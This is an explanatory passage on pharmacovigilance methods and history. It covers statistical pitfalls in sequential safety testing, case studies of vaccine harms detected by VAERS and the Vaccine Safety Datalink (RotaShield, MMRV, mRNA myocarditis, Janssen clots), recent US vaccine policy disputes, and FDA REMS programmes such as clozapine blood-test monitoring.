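**Confounding.** People who receive a product may differ from the comparison group in ways that affect their risk. Schuemie, Bu and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance*, measured this problem using records of the 2009 swine flu vaccine. Every month for nine months, they tested 93 outcomes that the vaccine could not plausibly cause, such as a bruised toe. At a 5% false alarm rate, about five should have raised a signal. When the researchers compared rates in vaccinated people with rates from the previous year, 28.0% of the outcomes raised a signal without any correction. MaxSPRT reduced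 this only to 18.3%, or 17 outcomes.

The researchers then used the outcomes to estimate how biased the comparison was. If harmless outcomes typically appear 20% more common after vaccination, for example, a 20% excess in another outcome is little evidence of harm. They adjusted the critical value for the average bias and its spread, which lowered the false alarm rate to 5.4%. The method assumes that the bias affecting a real harm resembles the bias affecting a bruised toe, which Schuemie and colleagues call "a leap of faith", though a smaller one than assuming no bias. The adjustment also makes real harms harder to detect.

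A better comparison can make the correction almost unnecessary. When the same researchers compared each vaccinated person's risk period with other periods in that person's life, the false alarm rate was 4.3% before any correction. In a doctoral thesis on vaccine surveillance, Leite (2018) reviewed 31 systems and found that only 75% of studies addressed confounding.

If the true background rate is 50% higher than analysts assume, the data for a harmless product look like those for a product that raises the risk by 50%. The power figures in the table above then become false alarm rates. The rate would be 45% for a programme with T = 20 and 98% for one with T = 100, so collecting more data makes a false alarm more likely. The conditional version of MaxSPRT allows for chance variation in the historical count, but not for a rate that has changed since.

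Background rates change, sometimes only because record-keeping has improved. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* (Davis, 2013) describes an early test of sequential methods on childhood vaccines. An older whooping cough vaccine appeared to carry a lower risk of seizures than its replacement, although trials had shown the opposite. The analysts traced the result to strong trends in recorded seizure rates, which probably arose because the participating sites had become better at collecting data.

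**Late and revised data.** Analysts cannot count the events in a 28-day risk period until it has passed, and records can take longer to arrive. If a product raises the risk by 50% but a third of the events have not yet reached the database, the observed count will equal the expected count and the test will not detect the harm. Analysts can wait for more complete data or adjust the expected count for the usual delay, but the adjustment will be wrong if the delay changes.

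Records can also change after analysts have used them. A hospital may correct a diagnosis, for example, so an event that contributed to a signal later disappears. Silva and Maro propose building a margin of error into the thresholds to allow for this. The table shows results from their simulations of the Poisson test.

| | No margin | Margin of 1 event | Margin of 3 events |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms if no event disappears | 4.8% | 3.2% | 1.4% |
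| False alarms if 1 event disappears | 8.5% | 4.7% | 1.4% |
| False alarms if 3 events disappear | 17.0% | 12.8% | 4.7% |
| Power to detect a doubled risk if no event disappears | 96% | 95% | 91% |
| Average number of events before a signal, if risk doubles and no event disappears | 16.1 | 18.5 | 23.4 |

Without a margin, three false events more than triple the false alarm rate. A margin of three prevents this, but if the data are sound, a real signal takes about seven more events to appear. Silva and Maro also applied their method to real data on a known harm. The ordinary test gave a signal at the first check, when 16 of the 20 events had occurred in the treated group. A margin of one event raised the threshold to 17, which would have delayed this correct warning until at least the next check.

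**Many outcomes.** The 5% false alarm rate applies to one outcome, so a programme that tests 20 unrelated outcomes has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% equally among the tests, giving each a false alarm rate of 0.25%. For e-values, this means raising the threshold from 20 to 400, which roughly doubles the time needed to detect a harm. *Family-wise Error Rate Control with E-values* (2025) develops methods for testing a fixed set of hypotheses together. A programme can also monitor fewer outcomes, but it might then miss an unexpected harm.

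Because of these errors, analysts need to check a signal with a different study design before treating it as evidence of harm. Gandhi and colleagues reviewed 18 vaccine studies, and only a third reported such a follow-up. Some of the others may have had no signal to follow up, or their follow-ups may have been published separately.

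## Monitoring vaccines during mass rollouts, from RotaShield to COVID-19

Vaccines need faster and more accurate monitoring than most drugs, because health services can give a new one to millions of healthy people within months. A rare harm can affect many of them before slow monitoring detects it, and a false alarm may lead people to refuse a vaccine that would have protected them.

The United States has had two main systems for monitoring vaccine safety since 1990. FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) run the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), a passive surveillance system. In the Vaccine Safety Datalink, an active surveillance system, CDC works with health plans that can link each member's vaccinations to later diagnoses. KFF's *How Does the Federal Government Monitor Vaccine Safety?* traces both to a 1986 law that Congress passed in response to a wave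 of lawsuits against vaccine makers.

### RotaShield and a bowel obstruction in infants

The FDA licensed RotaShield, Wyeth's infant vaccine against rotavirus, on 31 August 1998. The virus causes severe diarrhoea, and each year it put about 50,000 American children in hospital and killed 20 to 40.

In the trials before licensing, five of 10,054 vaccinated infants and one of 4,633 infants in the comparison groups developed intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into the next and blocks it. The rate was about twice as high among the vaccinated infants, but with only six cases the difference could easily have been chance. Three of the five vaccinated infants had fallen ill within about a week of a dose. According to CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*, the label listed intussusception as a possible side effect, and the Advisory Committee on Immunization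 Practices (ACIP), CDC's panel of outside experts, recommended monitoring for it. FDA also required Wyeth to fund a safety study at the health plan Kaiser Permanente in Northern California.

VAERS began receiving reports of intussusception in December 1998. Murphy, Gargiullo and colleagues (2001), in *Intussusception among infants given an oral rotavirus vaccine*, report that CDC began its investigation on 27 May 1999, after nine cases. By early July there were 15 cases, and infants had received about 1.5 million doses.

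The number of reports was no higher than chance would produce. Before the vaccine, hospitals in New York admitted about 51 infants per 100,000 for intussusception each year. One week of risk after each of 1.5 million doses adds up to about 28,800 infant-years, so about 15 infants would have fallen ill within a week of a dose anyway. VAERS had 12 reports of intussusception in that week.

CDC was suspicious for other reasons. Most of the infants became ill three to seven days after their first dose, and VAERS had received only four reports of intussusception after any other vaccine in the previous eight years. Doctors also report only some of the cases they see, and a later study estimated that VAERS had received 47% of them.

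CDC then turned to medical records. One infant at Kaiser and three in Minnesota had developed intussusception within a week of a dose. These implied rates of about 300 per 100,000 infant-years, roughly six times the usual rate, but neither study was large enough to establish a difference. On 16 July, CDC advised doctors to postpone vaccination until November. It had no proof, but it expected more data within months, and the rotavirus season was still four to six months away in most areas, so waiting would do little harm. Wyeth withdrew the vaccine in October.

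Larger studies confirmed the harm. CDC's *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception* reports that vaccinated infants were 30 to 37 times as likely as others to develop intussusception three to seven days after the first dose. The excess risk was between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 11,000. Experts at a workshop described in Peter and Myers's *Intussusception, Rotavirus, and Oral Vaccines* (2002) settled on about 1 in 10,000, down from initial estimates of 1 in 2,500 to 1 in 5,000.

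Some researchers at the National Institutes of Health thought even this was too high. They found little increase in hospital admissions for intussusception while the vaccine was in use, and suggested that the vaccine brought forward cases that would have happened later. If so, vaccinated infants should have had fewer cases than others after the first few weeks. CDC followed infants for longer and found about the same risk in both groups after three weeks, although the numbers were small. The experts at the workshop considered the idea unproven, partly because only about 13% of infants in the areas studied had received the vaccine.

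Rotavirus was then killing an estimated 452,000 children a year worldwide, so a risk of 1 in 10,000 could have been acceptable in countries where many infants died of it. Workshop participants discussed this difference between countries at length, but the American decision left those countries without the vaccine too.

RotaShield also led to larger trials before approval. *Evaluation of the Intussusception Risk after Pentavalent Rotavirus Vaccination in Finnish Infants* notes that the trials of the next two vaccines, RotaTeq and Rotarix, each enrolled more than 60,000 infants. Neither trial found an increased risk of intussusception. Years later, a study in Mini-Sentinel, the pilot for Sentinel, found that RotaTeq caused about 1.5 extra cases per 100,000 first doses, according to an interview with one of its researchers in *Rotavirus Vaccination and Intussusception Risk*. That is about a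 tenth of RotaShield's risk. If half of a trial's 60,000 infants received RotaTeq, it would have caused about half an extra case. The larger trials made it unlikely that another vaccine as risky as RotaShield would be approved, but they were too small to detect the risk that monitoring later found.

### The weekly cycle and the MMRV vaccine

RotaShield and rofecoxib made federal agencies want to detect harms sooner. In 2003, researchers analyzed the Datalink's old records week by week, as a faster system would have done, and detected the link between RotaShield and intussusception. According to *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*, rapid cycle analysis became a routine part of the Datalink's work in 2005.

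Researchers choose a short list of outcomes, based on the vaccine's trials, VAERS reports and published concerns. Every week, each health plan produces a file showing how many members received the vaccine and how many of them later had each outcome, broken down by age and sex. The file contains only five to ten variables, so weekly updates are practical. The researchers compare the running total with the expected number, using MaxSPRT to allow for the repeated tests. If the total crosses the threshold, they look for errors in the data, try other comparison groups and read the patients' medical charts.

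The first confirmed harm to emerge from this process came from a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and varicella (chickenpox), known as MMRV. FDA licensed it in 2005, and ACIP recommended it over separate MMR and varicella injections in 2006. Toddlers in the trials had more fevers after MMRV than after the separate injections. Fever can cause seizures in young children, but nobody knew whether MMRV would cause more seizures.

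The Datalink researchers began weekly monitoring of MMRV in 2007. After about 43,000 doses, given between February 2006 and August 2007, they found roughly twice as many febrile seizures 7 to 10 days after MMRV as after the separate injections. They told ACIP in February 2008, and it dropped its preference for the combined vaccine. CDC's *Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices* describes similar early results from a study by Merck, the manufacturer.

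The final analysis, *Measles-Mumps-Rubella-Varicella Combination Vaccine and the Risk of Febrile Seizures*, compared 83,107 children who received MMRV with 376,354 who received separate injections on the same day. The relative risk of a febrile seizure was 1.98, with one extra seizure for every 2,300 doses of MMRV. At that rate, the first 43,000 doses would have caused about 19 extra seizures. A self-controlled analysis gave a similar result.

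Passive surveillance would probably have missed this. Many toddlers have febrile seizures, and doctors already knew that the older MMR vaccine could cause them, so a few more would not have looked unusual. Even with the system, ACIP did not change its advice until more than two years after FDA licensed the vaccine, partly because weekly monitoring started late and the plans had given relatively few doses.

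### Myocarditis after the mRNA COVID-19 vaccines

When COVID-19 vaccination began in the United States on 14 December 2020, the Datalink was ready to monitor it. *Surveillance for Adverse Events After COVID-19 mRNA Vaccination* (2021) describes weekly monitoring of 23 serious outcomes among 10.2 million members of eight health plans. One was myocarditis, the heart inflammation that was later added to the EU's plan for Comirnaty, Pfizer's vaccine.

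The first warnings came from Israel and the US military. Israel had vaccinated its population unusually quickly, almost entirely with Pfizer's vaccine. On 28 February 2021, its health ministry told the CDC about a large number of myocarditis reports, particularly in young people, according to emails made public later. By late April, an Israeli review had counted 62 cases among more than 5 million vaccinated people, mostly in men under 30 after a second dose. The US military was investigating 14 cases by then. Its doctors later described 23 cases, all in male service members or other male military patients who developed chest pain within four days of an mRNA vaccine. The military had given about 2.8 million doses.

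CDC's advisers on vaccine safety were not yet convinced, noting on 17 May that rates in CDC's own systems were no higher than expected. But a week later, VAERS data showed more cases than expected among people aged 16 to 24 after a second dose.

By 26 June 2021, the Datalink's main analysis covered 6.2 million first doses and 5.7 million second doses. It compared people in the first three weeks after vaccination with similar vaccinated people in the following three weeks. None of the 23 outcomes met the criteria for a safety signal, according to CIDRAP, a news service at the University of Minnesota. However, this analysis combined everyone aged 12 and over. When the researchers looked only at people aged 12 to 39 in the first week after vaccination, myocarditis and pericarditis were about ten times as common as in the comparison period, an excess of about six cases per million doses.

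A combined analysis can hide such a large increase. Suppose a vaccine multiplies a risk by ten for one week, and only in young people. Their average risk over three weeks is then four times normal. If young people normally account for a tenth of all cases, the total for all ages rises by only 30%. The monitoring programme had the right harm on its list and enough records to find it, but its main test used too broad an age group and too long a period.

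Averages also hid how much the risk varied. *A Pharmacoepidemiological Study of Myocarditis and Pericarditis Following the First Dose* gives an early US estimate of 12.6 cases per million second doses. The table gives a breakdown based on VAERS reports. The rates for males under 25 come from *The COVID-19 pandemic in children and young people during 2022–24*. The other rates come from *SARS-CoV-2 Related Myocarditis*, date from June 2021 and include pericarditis.

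| Group | Reported cases per million second doses |
|---|---|
| Males aged 12 to 15 | 71 (Pfizer) |
| Males aged 16 to 17 | 106 (Pfizer) |
| Males aged 18 to 24 | 52 (Pfizer), 56 (Moderna) |
| Males aged 30 and over | 2.4 |
| Females under 30 | 4.2 |
| Females aged 30 and over | 1.0 |

More than three-quarters of the early cases followed a second dose. About 96% of the patients under 30 went into hospital, and 87% had no remaining symptoms when they left.

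In VAERS, the Moderna and Pfizer vaccines look about equally risky for young men, but studies based on complete health records found a higher risk with Moderna's. In Denmark, 9.4 per 100,000 males aged 12 to 39 developed myocarditis or pericarditis within 28 days of a second Moderna dose, compared with 1.8 for Pfizer, according to *Myocarditis or Pericarditis Following mRNA COVID-19 Vaccination*. In French and Nordic data, the excess risk for young people was also three to five times as high with Moderna's vaccine as with Pfizer's, and the Datalink later found a higher risk with Moderna too. Active surveillance had not found the harm first, but it found a difference that mattered to anyone choosing between the vaccines.

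FDA added a warning about myocarditis and pericarditis to both vaccines on 25 June 2021, almost four months after Israel's message to CDC. CDC continued to recommend vaccination for everyone aged 12 and over. *COVID-19 Vaccination and the Rate of Immune and Autoimmune Adverse Events* reports CDC's estimate that a million second doses in males aged 12 to 29 would prevent 560 hospital admissions, 138 intensive care admissions and six deaths from COVID-19. The same doses would lead to about 40 reported cases of myocarditis. This comparison strongly favoured vaccination, but it depended on how much virus was circulating and how many people were already immune.

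Other advice changed as the differences became clearer. In October 2021, Sweden and Finland stopped giving Moderna's vaccine to some younger people. In February 2022, the CDC said that an eight-week gap between doses might be best for some people, especially males aged 12 to 39, because a longer gap might reduce the risk of myocarditis.

### Blood clots after the Janssen vaccine

FDA authorised Janssen's COVID-19 vaccine on 27 February 2021. On 13 April, FDA and CDC recommended a pause in its use after VAERS received six reports of clots in the veins that drain the brain, together with low platelet counts. All six patients were women aged 18 to 48. By then, Americans had received about 6.8 million doses.

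Six cases were enough because serious clots are so unusual in patients with few platelets, which help blood to clot. European regulators had also just linked the same disorder to AstraZeneca's vaccine, which uses similar technology. Doctors needed to know quickly because heparin, a common treatment for clots, could make these patients worse.

The pause lasted ten days. FDA and CDC found 15 cases among about 8 million doses, all in women, most of them under 50, and let vaccination resume with a warning. In December 2021, CDC advised people to choose an mRNA vaccine instead where possible. By the time FDA restricted the Janssen vaccine in May 2022, the agency had confirmed 60 cases, or about one for every 300,000 doses, and nine of them were fatal.

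The Datalink was unlikely to find this harm first. Its members make up about 3% of the US population. If they had received 3% of the doses given before the pause, or about 200,000, the expected number of cases among them would have been less than one. For a harm this rare, collecting reports from the whole country was more useful. The Datalink later helped confirm a less rare harm of the same vaccine, Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves.

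### A stroke signal that later data did not confirm

In January 2023, CDC and FDA announced that the Datalink had detected a possible increase in ischaemic strokes, which are caused by blocked blood vessels, after Pfizer's bivalent booster. The booster targeted both the original virus and the Omicron variant. About 550,000 members aged 65 and over had received it, and 130 of them had a stroke in the following three weeks, a rate almost 50% higher than in the three weeks after that.

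The agencies announced the signal but said it was unlikely to represent a true risk, and they did not change their advice. No similar increase appeared in VAERS, in records from Medicare (the federal insurance programme for older people) or the Department of Veterans Affairs, or in data from other countries. One possible explanation was that unusually few strokes occurred in the comparison weeks, which would make the first three weeks look worse.

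A later study of 5.4 million vaccinated people in Medicare found no clear increase in stroke after the bivalent booster alone. It found a small increase among people who had received a high-dose or adjuvanted flu vaccine on the same day, possibly because of the flu vaccine. The signal was therefore probably a false alarm about the booster, but it led researchers to examine the combination more closely.

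### What active surveillance added

The table compares the five cases. The number of doses before each signal covers only the group in which the signal appeared, so the Datalink figures are much smaller than the national totals.

| Vaccine and suspected harm | Doses or people before the signal | Time from first use to signal | Where the signal first appeared | Time from signal to action | Later estimate |
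|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RotaShield, intussusception | About 1.5 million doses | 9 months | VAERS | 7 weeks | About 1 in 10,000 infants |
| MMRV, febrile seizures | About 43,000 doses | About 18 months | Datalink | About 6 months | 1 extra seizure per 2,300 doses |
| mRNA vaccines, myocarditis | Millions of people in Israel | 2 to 4 months | Israel, then the US military | 2 to 4 months | About 1 in 10,000 males aged 16 to 17 after a second Pfizer dose |
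| Janssen, clots with low platelets | 6.8 million doses | 6 weeks | VAERS | Days | About 1 in 300,000 doses |
| Pfizer bivalent, stroke | About 550,000 people aged 65 and over | Less than 5 months | Datalink | No change in advice | Not confirmed |

The Datalink was first to find only one of the four established harms. Passive surveillance did well when the illness was unusual and began soon after vaccination. It also did better when doctors were already alert to the illness, as they were with RotaShield because its label mentioned intussusception.

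The Datalink might have found RotaShield's harm earlier if weekly analysis had existed in 1999. One of CDC's later studies included 56,253 vaccinated infants from ten health plans. If the vaccine caused one case per 10,000 infants, it would have caused three by the time about 30,000 of them had received it, compared with a background of about 0.3 in the week after a dose. That difference would usually be enough to produce a signal in MaxSPRT. But 30,000 is more than half the group, so the signal might have come only a few weeks or months sooner, or less if the records arrived slowly.

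Active surveillance has been most valuable after somebody suspected a harm. It measured the RotaShield risk well enough to correct CDC's early estimates, and it revealed the difference between the mRNA vaccines. It can also reassure officials, as it did with the meningitis vaccine Menactra. Soon after FDA licensed Menactra in 2005, VAERS received a small cluster of reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome. The Datalink was already monitoring the vaccine and showed no increase, which helped officials continue vaccinating while they planned a larger study. The early reassurance was limited because few Datalink members had received the vaccine and the syndrome is very rare.

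Earlier detection also does not help if officials wait to act. For myocarditis, more time passed between the first Israeli warning and the US label change than between the start of vaccination and that warning. Some of the time after the warning went to establishing that the pattern was real, but CDC could have analyzed data on young men separately sooner.

### The dispute over labels and advice since 2025

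In 2025, FDA ordered Pfizer and Moderna to expand their myocarditis warnings. According to the new labels, approved in June, the risk has been highest in males aged 12 to 24, at about 27 cases per million doses of the 2023–2024 vaccines, and some heart scans remained abnormal months later. FDA also narrowed who can receive the vaccines. The latest version of Spikevax, Moderna's original COVID-19 vaccine, is approved for everyone aged 65 and over, but for younger people only if a condition puts them at high risk (Moderna, 2026).

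Vinay Prasad, then head of FDA's vaccine centre, and Martin Makary, then FDA commissioner, defended the new approach in a medical journal. They argued that FDA should approve a product only when it is substantially certain that the benefits outweigh the risks, and that nobody knows whether a healthy child who has already had several infections gains from another dose. *Rational Discourse Is Hard at Work at the FDA*, a supportive blog post from Popular Rationalism, summarises their argument. The American Academy of Pediatrics disagreed about the youngest children and continued to recommend vaccination for everyone aged 6 to 23 months, because COVID-19 puts relatively many of them in hospital.

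In November 2025, Prasad told FDA staff in a memo that COVID-19 vaccines had killed at least ten children. Twelve former FDA commissioners objected that agency staff had already reviewed such reports and reached different conclusions. The Defender's *FDA Official Urged Fatal Myocarditis Warning on COVID Vaccine Labels* reports that FDA later reduced the number to seven and judged the vaccines less likely to be responsible. On 5 December, an FDA safety expert recommended a label warning about fatal myocarditis, but FDA had still not added one ten months later.

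The Defender, whose publisher Children's Health Defense campaigns against many vaccine policies, quotes critics who blame political and commercial interests for the lack of a warning. Another possible reason is that the evidence is too weak for FDA staff to agree on. A report of a death after vaccination cannot establish the cause by itself, but an autopsy that finds myocarditis a few days after a dose, with no sign of infection, is much stronger evidence. Americans can now browse VAERS reports in FDA's merged Adverse Event Monitoring System, with a notice that they "do not prove causation", according to the Association of Immunization Managers' *The FDA's New Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) Database*.

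The government has also changed who turns safety findings into advice. In June 2025, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. removed all 17 members of ACIP, the committee that had acted on the RotaShield and MMRV findings. He said this was necessary to rebuild public trust. Becker's Hospital Review's *7 major vaccine policy changes in 2025* notes that several of the new members have a history of scepticism about vaccines. In September, the new committee voted against using MMRV in children under four, citing the seizure risk. Critics replied that the risk had been known for years, and that CDC already preferred separate injections for the first dose but let parents choose.

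In January 2026, CDC's acting director approved a new childhood vaccine schedule without the usual ACIP process. The Congressional Research Service's *The 2026 Childhood Immunization Schedule* lists the government's reasons as differences from other countries' schedules, public trust and vaccine safety. The American Medical Association objected that changes on this scale need expert and public input and a clear scientific justification, which it said the decision lacked (quoted in Infection Control Today, 2026). The American Academy of Pediatrics is challenging both the schedule and the way Kennedy formed the new ACIP in court.

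## REMS and the sale of drugs under safety conditions

Some drugs carry a serious known risk but help patients who have few other options. The FDA can allow the sale of such a drug on condition that the company runs a safety programme called a REMS. In the lightest programmes, patients only receive a leaflet. In the strictest, a pharmacist may not hand over the drug until a doctor has reported a blood test.

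### How FDA imposes, changes and ends a REMS

FDA can require a REMS before it approves a drug, or later if new safety information emerges. *FDA Lacks Comprehensive Data to Determine Whether Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies* (2013), a review by the Office of Inspector General at HHS, FDA's parent department, lists the factors FDA must consider first: the number of likely users, the seriousness of their illness, the expected benefit, the length of treatment, the severity and background rate of the harms, and whether the active ingredient is new to the US market. FDA then tells the company which measures it wants. The company drafts the programme, and the two sides revise it until FDA approves it.

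The mildest measure is a medication guide, a leaflet about the drug's risks that patients receive with it. Above this is a communication plan, under which the company writes to doctors or informs them through professional societies. The strictest measures are elements to assure safe use (ETASU), of which the law allows six:

- Doctors must have particular training, experience or certification to prescribe the drug.
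- Pharmacies and others who dispense it must obtain certification.
- Only certain places, such as hospitals, may dispense it.
- Patients may receive it only with proof that they can use it safely, such as a laboratory result.
- Doctors must monitor each patient.
- Each patient must join a register.

FDA may impose these restrictions only if it would otherwise refuse or withdraw approval. Each restriction must address a specific serious risk listed on the drug's label and must not unduly burden patients' access to the drug, especially for people who are seriously ill or have trouble getting care. A company that breaks the rules of its programme faces the same fines and misbranding charge as one that neglects a required study.

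FDA and the company can revise a programme as evidence accumulates. FDA can also stop requiring assessments after three years if it decides the company has the drug's risks under control. At first, FDA required a REMS for every drug that had a medication guide. It changed this policy in 2011, and by the end of that year it had dropped 100 of the 199 programmes it had approved since 2008. Of those 100, 92 had consisted only of a medication guide, which FDA could still require under other rules.

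### Alosetron's return to the market

The best argument for such restrictions is that some drugs would be unavailable without them. FDA approved alosetron (Lotronex) in February 2000 for women with irritable bowel syndrome whose main symptom was diarrhoea. The manufacturer withdrew it that November, after reports of severe constipation and of bowel damage from poor blood flow, including some deaths. Many patients said nothing else had helped them and asked for the drug back.

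In June 2002, FDA allowed alosetron back on the market for women with severe symptoms. Doctors had to enrol in a prescribing programme, and patients had to sign an agreement that explained the risks. FDA later turned these conditions into a REMS, which it has since ended. Restricted sale restored a choice that patients had lost when the drug was withdrawn. It is harder to know how much safer the restrictions made treatment, because they also limited the drug to fewer patients, and that alone would reduce the number of injuries.

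### What must happen before a pharmacy dispenses clozapine

Clozapine, an antipsychotic, can cause severe neutropenia, a shortage of the white blood cells called neutrophils. An ordinary infection can then be fatal. FDA's *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) for Clozapine Products* (2024), a briefing for the agency's outside advisers, describes the final design of the drug's ETASU programme, which FDA never fully enforced.

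Before prescribing clozapine, a doctor had to read a guide, pass a knowledge test and register. The doctor then explained the risk to the patient, checked the patient's neutrophil count and sent the result to the programme with an enrolment form. The pharmacy appointed a representative, who also had to pass a test and register. Wholesalers agreed to supply only certified pharmacies.

The patient needed a blood test every week for the first six months, every two weeks for the next six, and every month after that, or about 39 tests in the first year. Once a month, the doctor or a colleague submitted a form with the results. Each time an outpatient came to collect the drug, the pharmacist had to request an authorisation number by phone or online. The system was designed to refuse if any of the following applied:

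- The patient was not enrolled, or the programme had recorded the treatment as interrupted or stopped.
- The programme had received no form in the past 37 days.
- The patient had missed a test and the doctor had not authorised treatment without it.
- The latest count was too low and the doctor had not confirmed that the benefits of continuing outweighed the risk. For most patients, too low meant fewer than 1,000 neutrophils per microlitre of blood.

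If the form was the only thing overdue, the pharmacist could supply a recent, acceptable count instead, but no more than three times a year for each outpatient. A patient with a normal count could therefore be refused clozapine because the clinic had not sent a form, even though a patient with a low count could receive it if the doctor signed for it.

### Who judges whether a programme works

The company assesses its own programme. On the standard schedule, it reports to FDA within 18 months, three years and seven years of the programme's approval. When the risks are most serious, FDA often asks for reports every six or 12 months. Makers of generic drugs do not have to follow a schedule. An FDA team of risk management specialists, drug reviewers and compliance staff judges each report and aims to finish within 60 days.

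The Inspector General examined the latest assessments due by the end of 2011 for 49 programmes. In 23 of the assessments, companies had left out some of the information FDA requested. Ten of the 49 were late, by a median of 17 days. The table shows what FDA's reviewers concluded about the programmes.

| Strictest measure in the programme | Programmes examined | Met all goals | Did not meet all goals | FDA could not tell or did not say |
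|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medication guide | 11 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Communication plan | 19 | 2 | 10 | 7 |
| ETASU | 19 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Total | 49 | 7 | 21 | 21 |

These results do not mean that 42 programmes failed to protect patients. When FDA decided that a programme had missed its goals, it was usually because patients or prescribers did not know enough about the risks. Patients' knowledge of a drug does not show whether they had their blood tests. Many companies measured knowledge with surveys, which FDA criticised for small or unrepresentative samples. The more serious problem is that for more than half of the ETASU programmes, FDA had no conclusion about whether they met their goals, although it would not have allowed these drugs to be sold without the restrictions.

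FDA also did little with the reports. Its reviewers had found 22 problems in earlier assessments, and 19 were still present in the next ones. The law required the agency to evaluate the ETASU of at least one drug a year, but by the end of 2011 it had done so for only one of 32, the acne drug isotretinoin. It could punish companies for late reports but had not done so, and it had no power to punish them for leaving out information requested only in its assessment plan.

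FDA agreed with six of the seven recommendations made by the HHS Office of Inspector General. The exception was a recommendation that FDA ask Congress for the power to enforce its assessment plans. In March 2025, the office closed this recommendation as implemented, along with one on faster reviews. The recommendation only required FDA to ask for the power, so its closure does not show that Congress granted it.

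In a 2020 review, the Inspector General again found that the effectiveness of the programmes for opioid painkillers was uncertain. An obvious weakness of the programme for long-acting opioids was that it made companies offer training to prescribers without requiring prescribers to take it.

### The evidence behind clozapine's blood tests

When FDA approved clozapine in 1989, the label stated that distribution depended on the required blood tests. In trials, 15 of the 1,743 Americans who took the drug had developed severe neutropenia, and FDA estimated the first-year risk at 1.3%. Of 112 cases reported worldwide by the end of 1986, 35% were fatal. At these rates, four or five of every 1,000 patients would die in the first year if doctors caught cases no earlier than they had in the reported cases.

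By August 1997, with weekly testing in place, only 19 of 585 cases (3%) had been fatal. FDA considers this evidence that testing prevents deaths. Testing probably does, because a doctor who sees the count falling can stop the drug before an infection starts. But the comparison exaggerates the benefit if frequent tests also find cases that would have resolved unnoticed, since these lower the fatal share without any deaths being prevented.

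The danger is also greatest early in treatment. Among nearly 97,000 American patients, the rate peaked at 29.1 cases per 1,000 person-years between the second and third months, according to data the manufacturer Novartis submitted in 1997. It fell to 0.7 between six months and two years, and to 0.2 after three and a half years. The last rate was still far above the background rate of 0.003 to 0.007, but it was small in absolute terms.

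Novartis calculated that if all testing stopped after six months, there would be 3.6 cases per 1,000 person-years. The rate was about 3 for sulfasalazine, a drug sold without mandatory blood tests, and at least 8 for ticlopidine. FDA's advisers recommended making the tests optional after the first year, but FDA did not agree. In 1998, it let patients switch from weekly to fortnightly tests after six months, and in 2005 it allowed monthly tests after a year.

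Benign ethnic neutropenia, a naturally low neutrophil count that does no apparent harm, is common among people of African descent and some Middle Eastern groups. Until 2015, the programmes applied the same neutrophil limits to people with this condition as to everyone else, which kept many African Americans from starting clozapine. FDA then set separate limits for people with the condition and lowered the limits for other patients. It also allowed patients to restart clozapine after severe neutropenia if their doctors judged that the benefits outweighed the risk.

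### Ten years of partial enforcement

By 2008, clozapine's manufacturers were running six separate programmes, and a patient who changed to another company's product had to enrol again. FDA approved a single shared REMS in September 2015 to simplify this. The companies had 90 days to combine the records of 50,000 prescribers, 28,000 pharmacies and 90,000 patients. Data transfers failed, callers waited a long time for help, and many patients had trouble getting their medicine.

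FDA postponed the requirements, then phased some of them in. From May 2016, patients had to be enrolled and have at least one blood count on file. From February 2019, prescribers and pharmacies had to be certified. FDA never enforced the rule that the count must be recent. In August 2016, the companies estimated that this rule would have blocked 52% of patients. Some of those patients had been tested, but their doctors had not entered the results.

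In November 2021, the programme moved to a new administrator, and everyone had to re-register. Patients again lost access to treatment, and the FDA suspended enforcement of all the main checks. About 65% of outpatients still took part, although pharmacies no longer needed the programme's permission to dispense.

The new forms also produced false records of severe neutropenia. Laboratories often report neutrophils in thousands, so a count of 8,000 appears as 8. Some staff entered the 8 in a field that expected the full number, and the programme recorded a healthy patient as having almost no neutrophils. The number of patients with an apparent severe neutropenia result rose from between 94 and 241 in earlier reporting periods to 5,467 in the first period after the change.

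Many of these errors reached FDA's adverse event database. When FDA examined reports of counts below 10, it found 2,512 that were probably wrong. By August 2024, the companies had corrected or cancelled only 380 reports. The register was also meant to show what happened to patients who developed neutropenia because of clozapine. Doctors reported this for 319 patients in one period and 390 in the next, but the companies obtained an outcome for only seven.

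### Whether patients had the tests

According to the companies' assessments, the programme worked well. From April 2022, more than 90% of patients whose doctors submitted a form had the expected number of test results. But these figures leave out patients who did not take part and those whose doctors did not submit a form.

FDA used Sentinel to study a wider group, including patients outside the programme. The table shows how often insurance claims recorded a neutrophil test before treatment and during its first six months, when patients should have about four tests a month.

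| | January 2010 to September 2015 | October 2015 to December 2019 | January 2020 to April 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested in the 30 days before starting | 69% | 65% | 63% |
| No recorded test in the first six months | 16% | 20% | 22% |
| Median tests per month among the rest | 2.3 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Never more than 10 days between tests | 10% | 9% | 7% |
| Never more than 33 days between tests | 41% | 38% | 36% |

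The table probably understates testing. Insurers often pay hospitals a single sum for a patient's care, so individual blood tests may not appear in the claims. The analysis also counted people as new users after only 30 days without collecting clozapine, so some may have been long-term patients. Among people with no clozapine in the previous six months, the median was higher, at 3.8 tests a month in the first period and 3.1 in the last. Even in this group, only about 12% to 17% never went more than 10 days between tests.

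Despite these gaps, FDA found few deaths. In a study of 6,488 patients taking clozapine in the Department of Veterans Affairs health system, about 0.4% developed severe neutropenia in the first year. Two deaths during patients' first continuous course of treatment were probably due to neutropenia caused by clozapine. The patients were mostly men, and care in this system may differ from care elsewhere. In insurance data, the rate of hospital admissions for neutropenia was 5.9 per 1,000 person-years in the first six months of clozapine treatment, compared with 2.7 for olanzapine, another antipsychotic. The insurance data could have missed people who died before reaching a hospital.

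Less testing than the label recommends may be enough to catch most cases, or doctors may test more carefully when a patient seems to be at risk. Testing is still necessary under either explanation. FDA concluded that frequent tests were still needed, but it could not determine how much the REMS had contributed to patients' safety.

### The cost of going without clozapine

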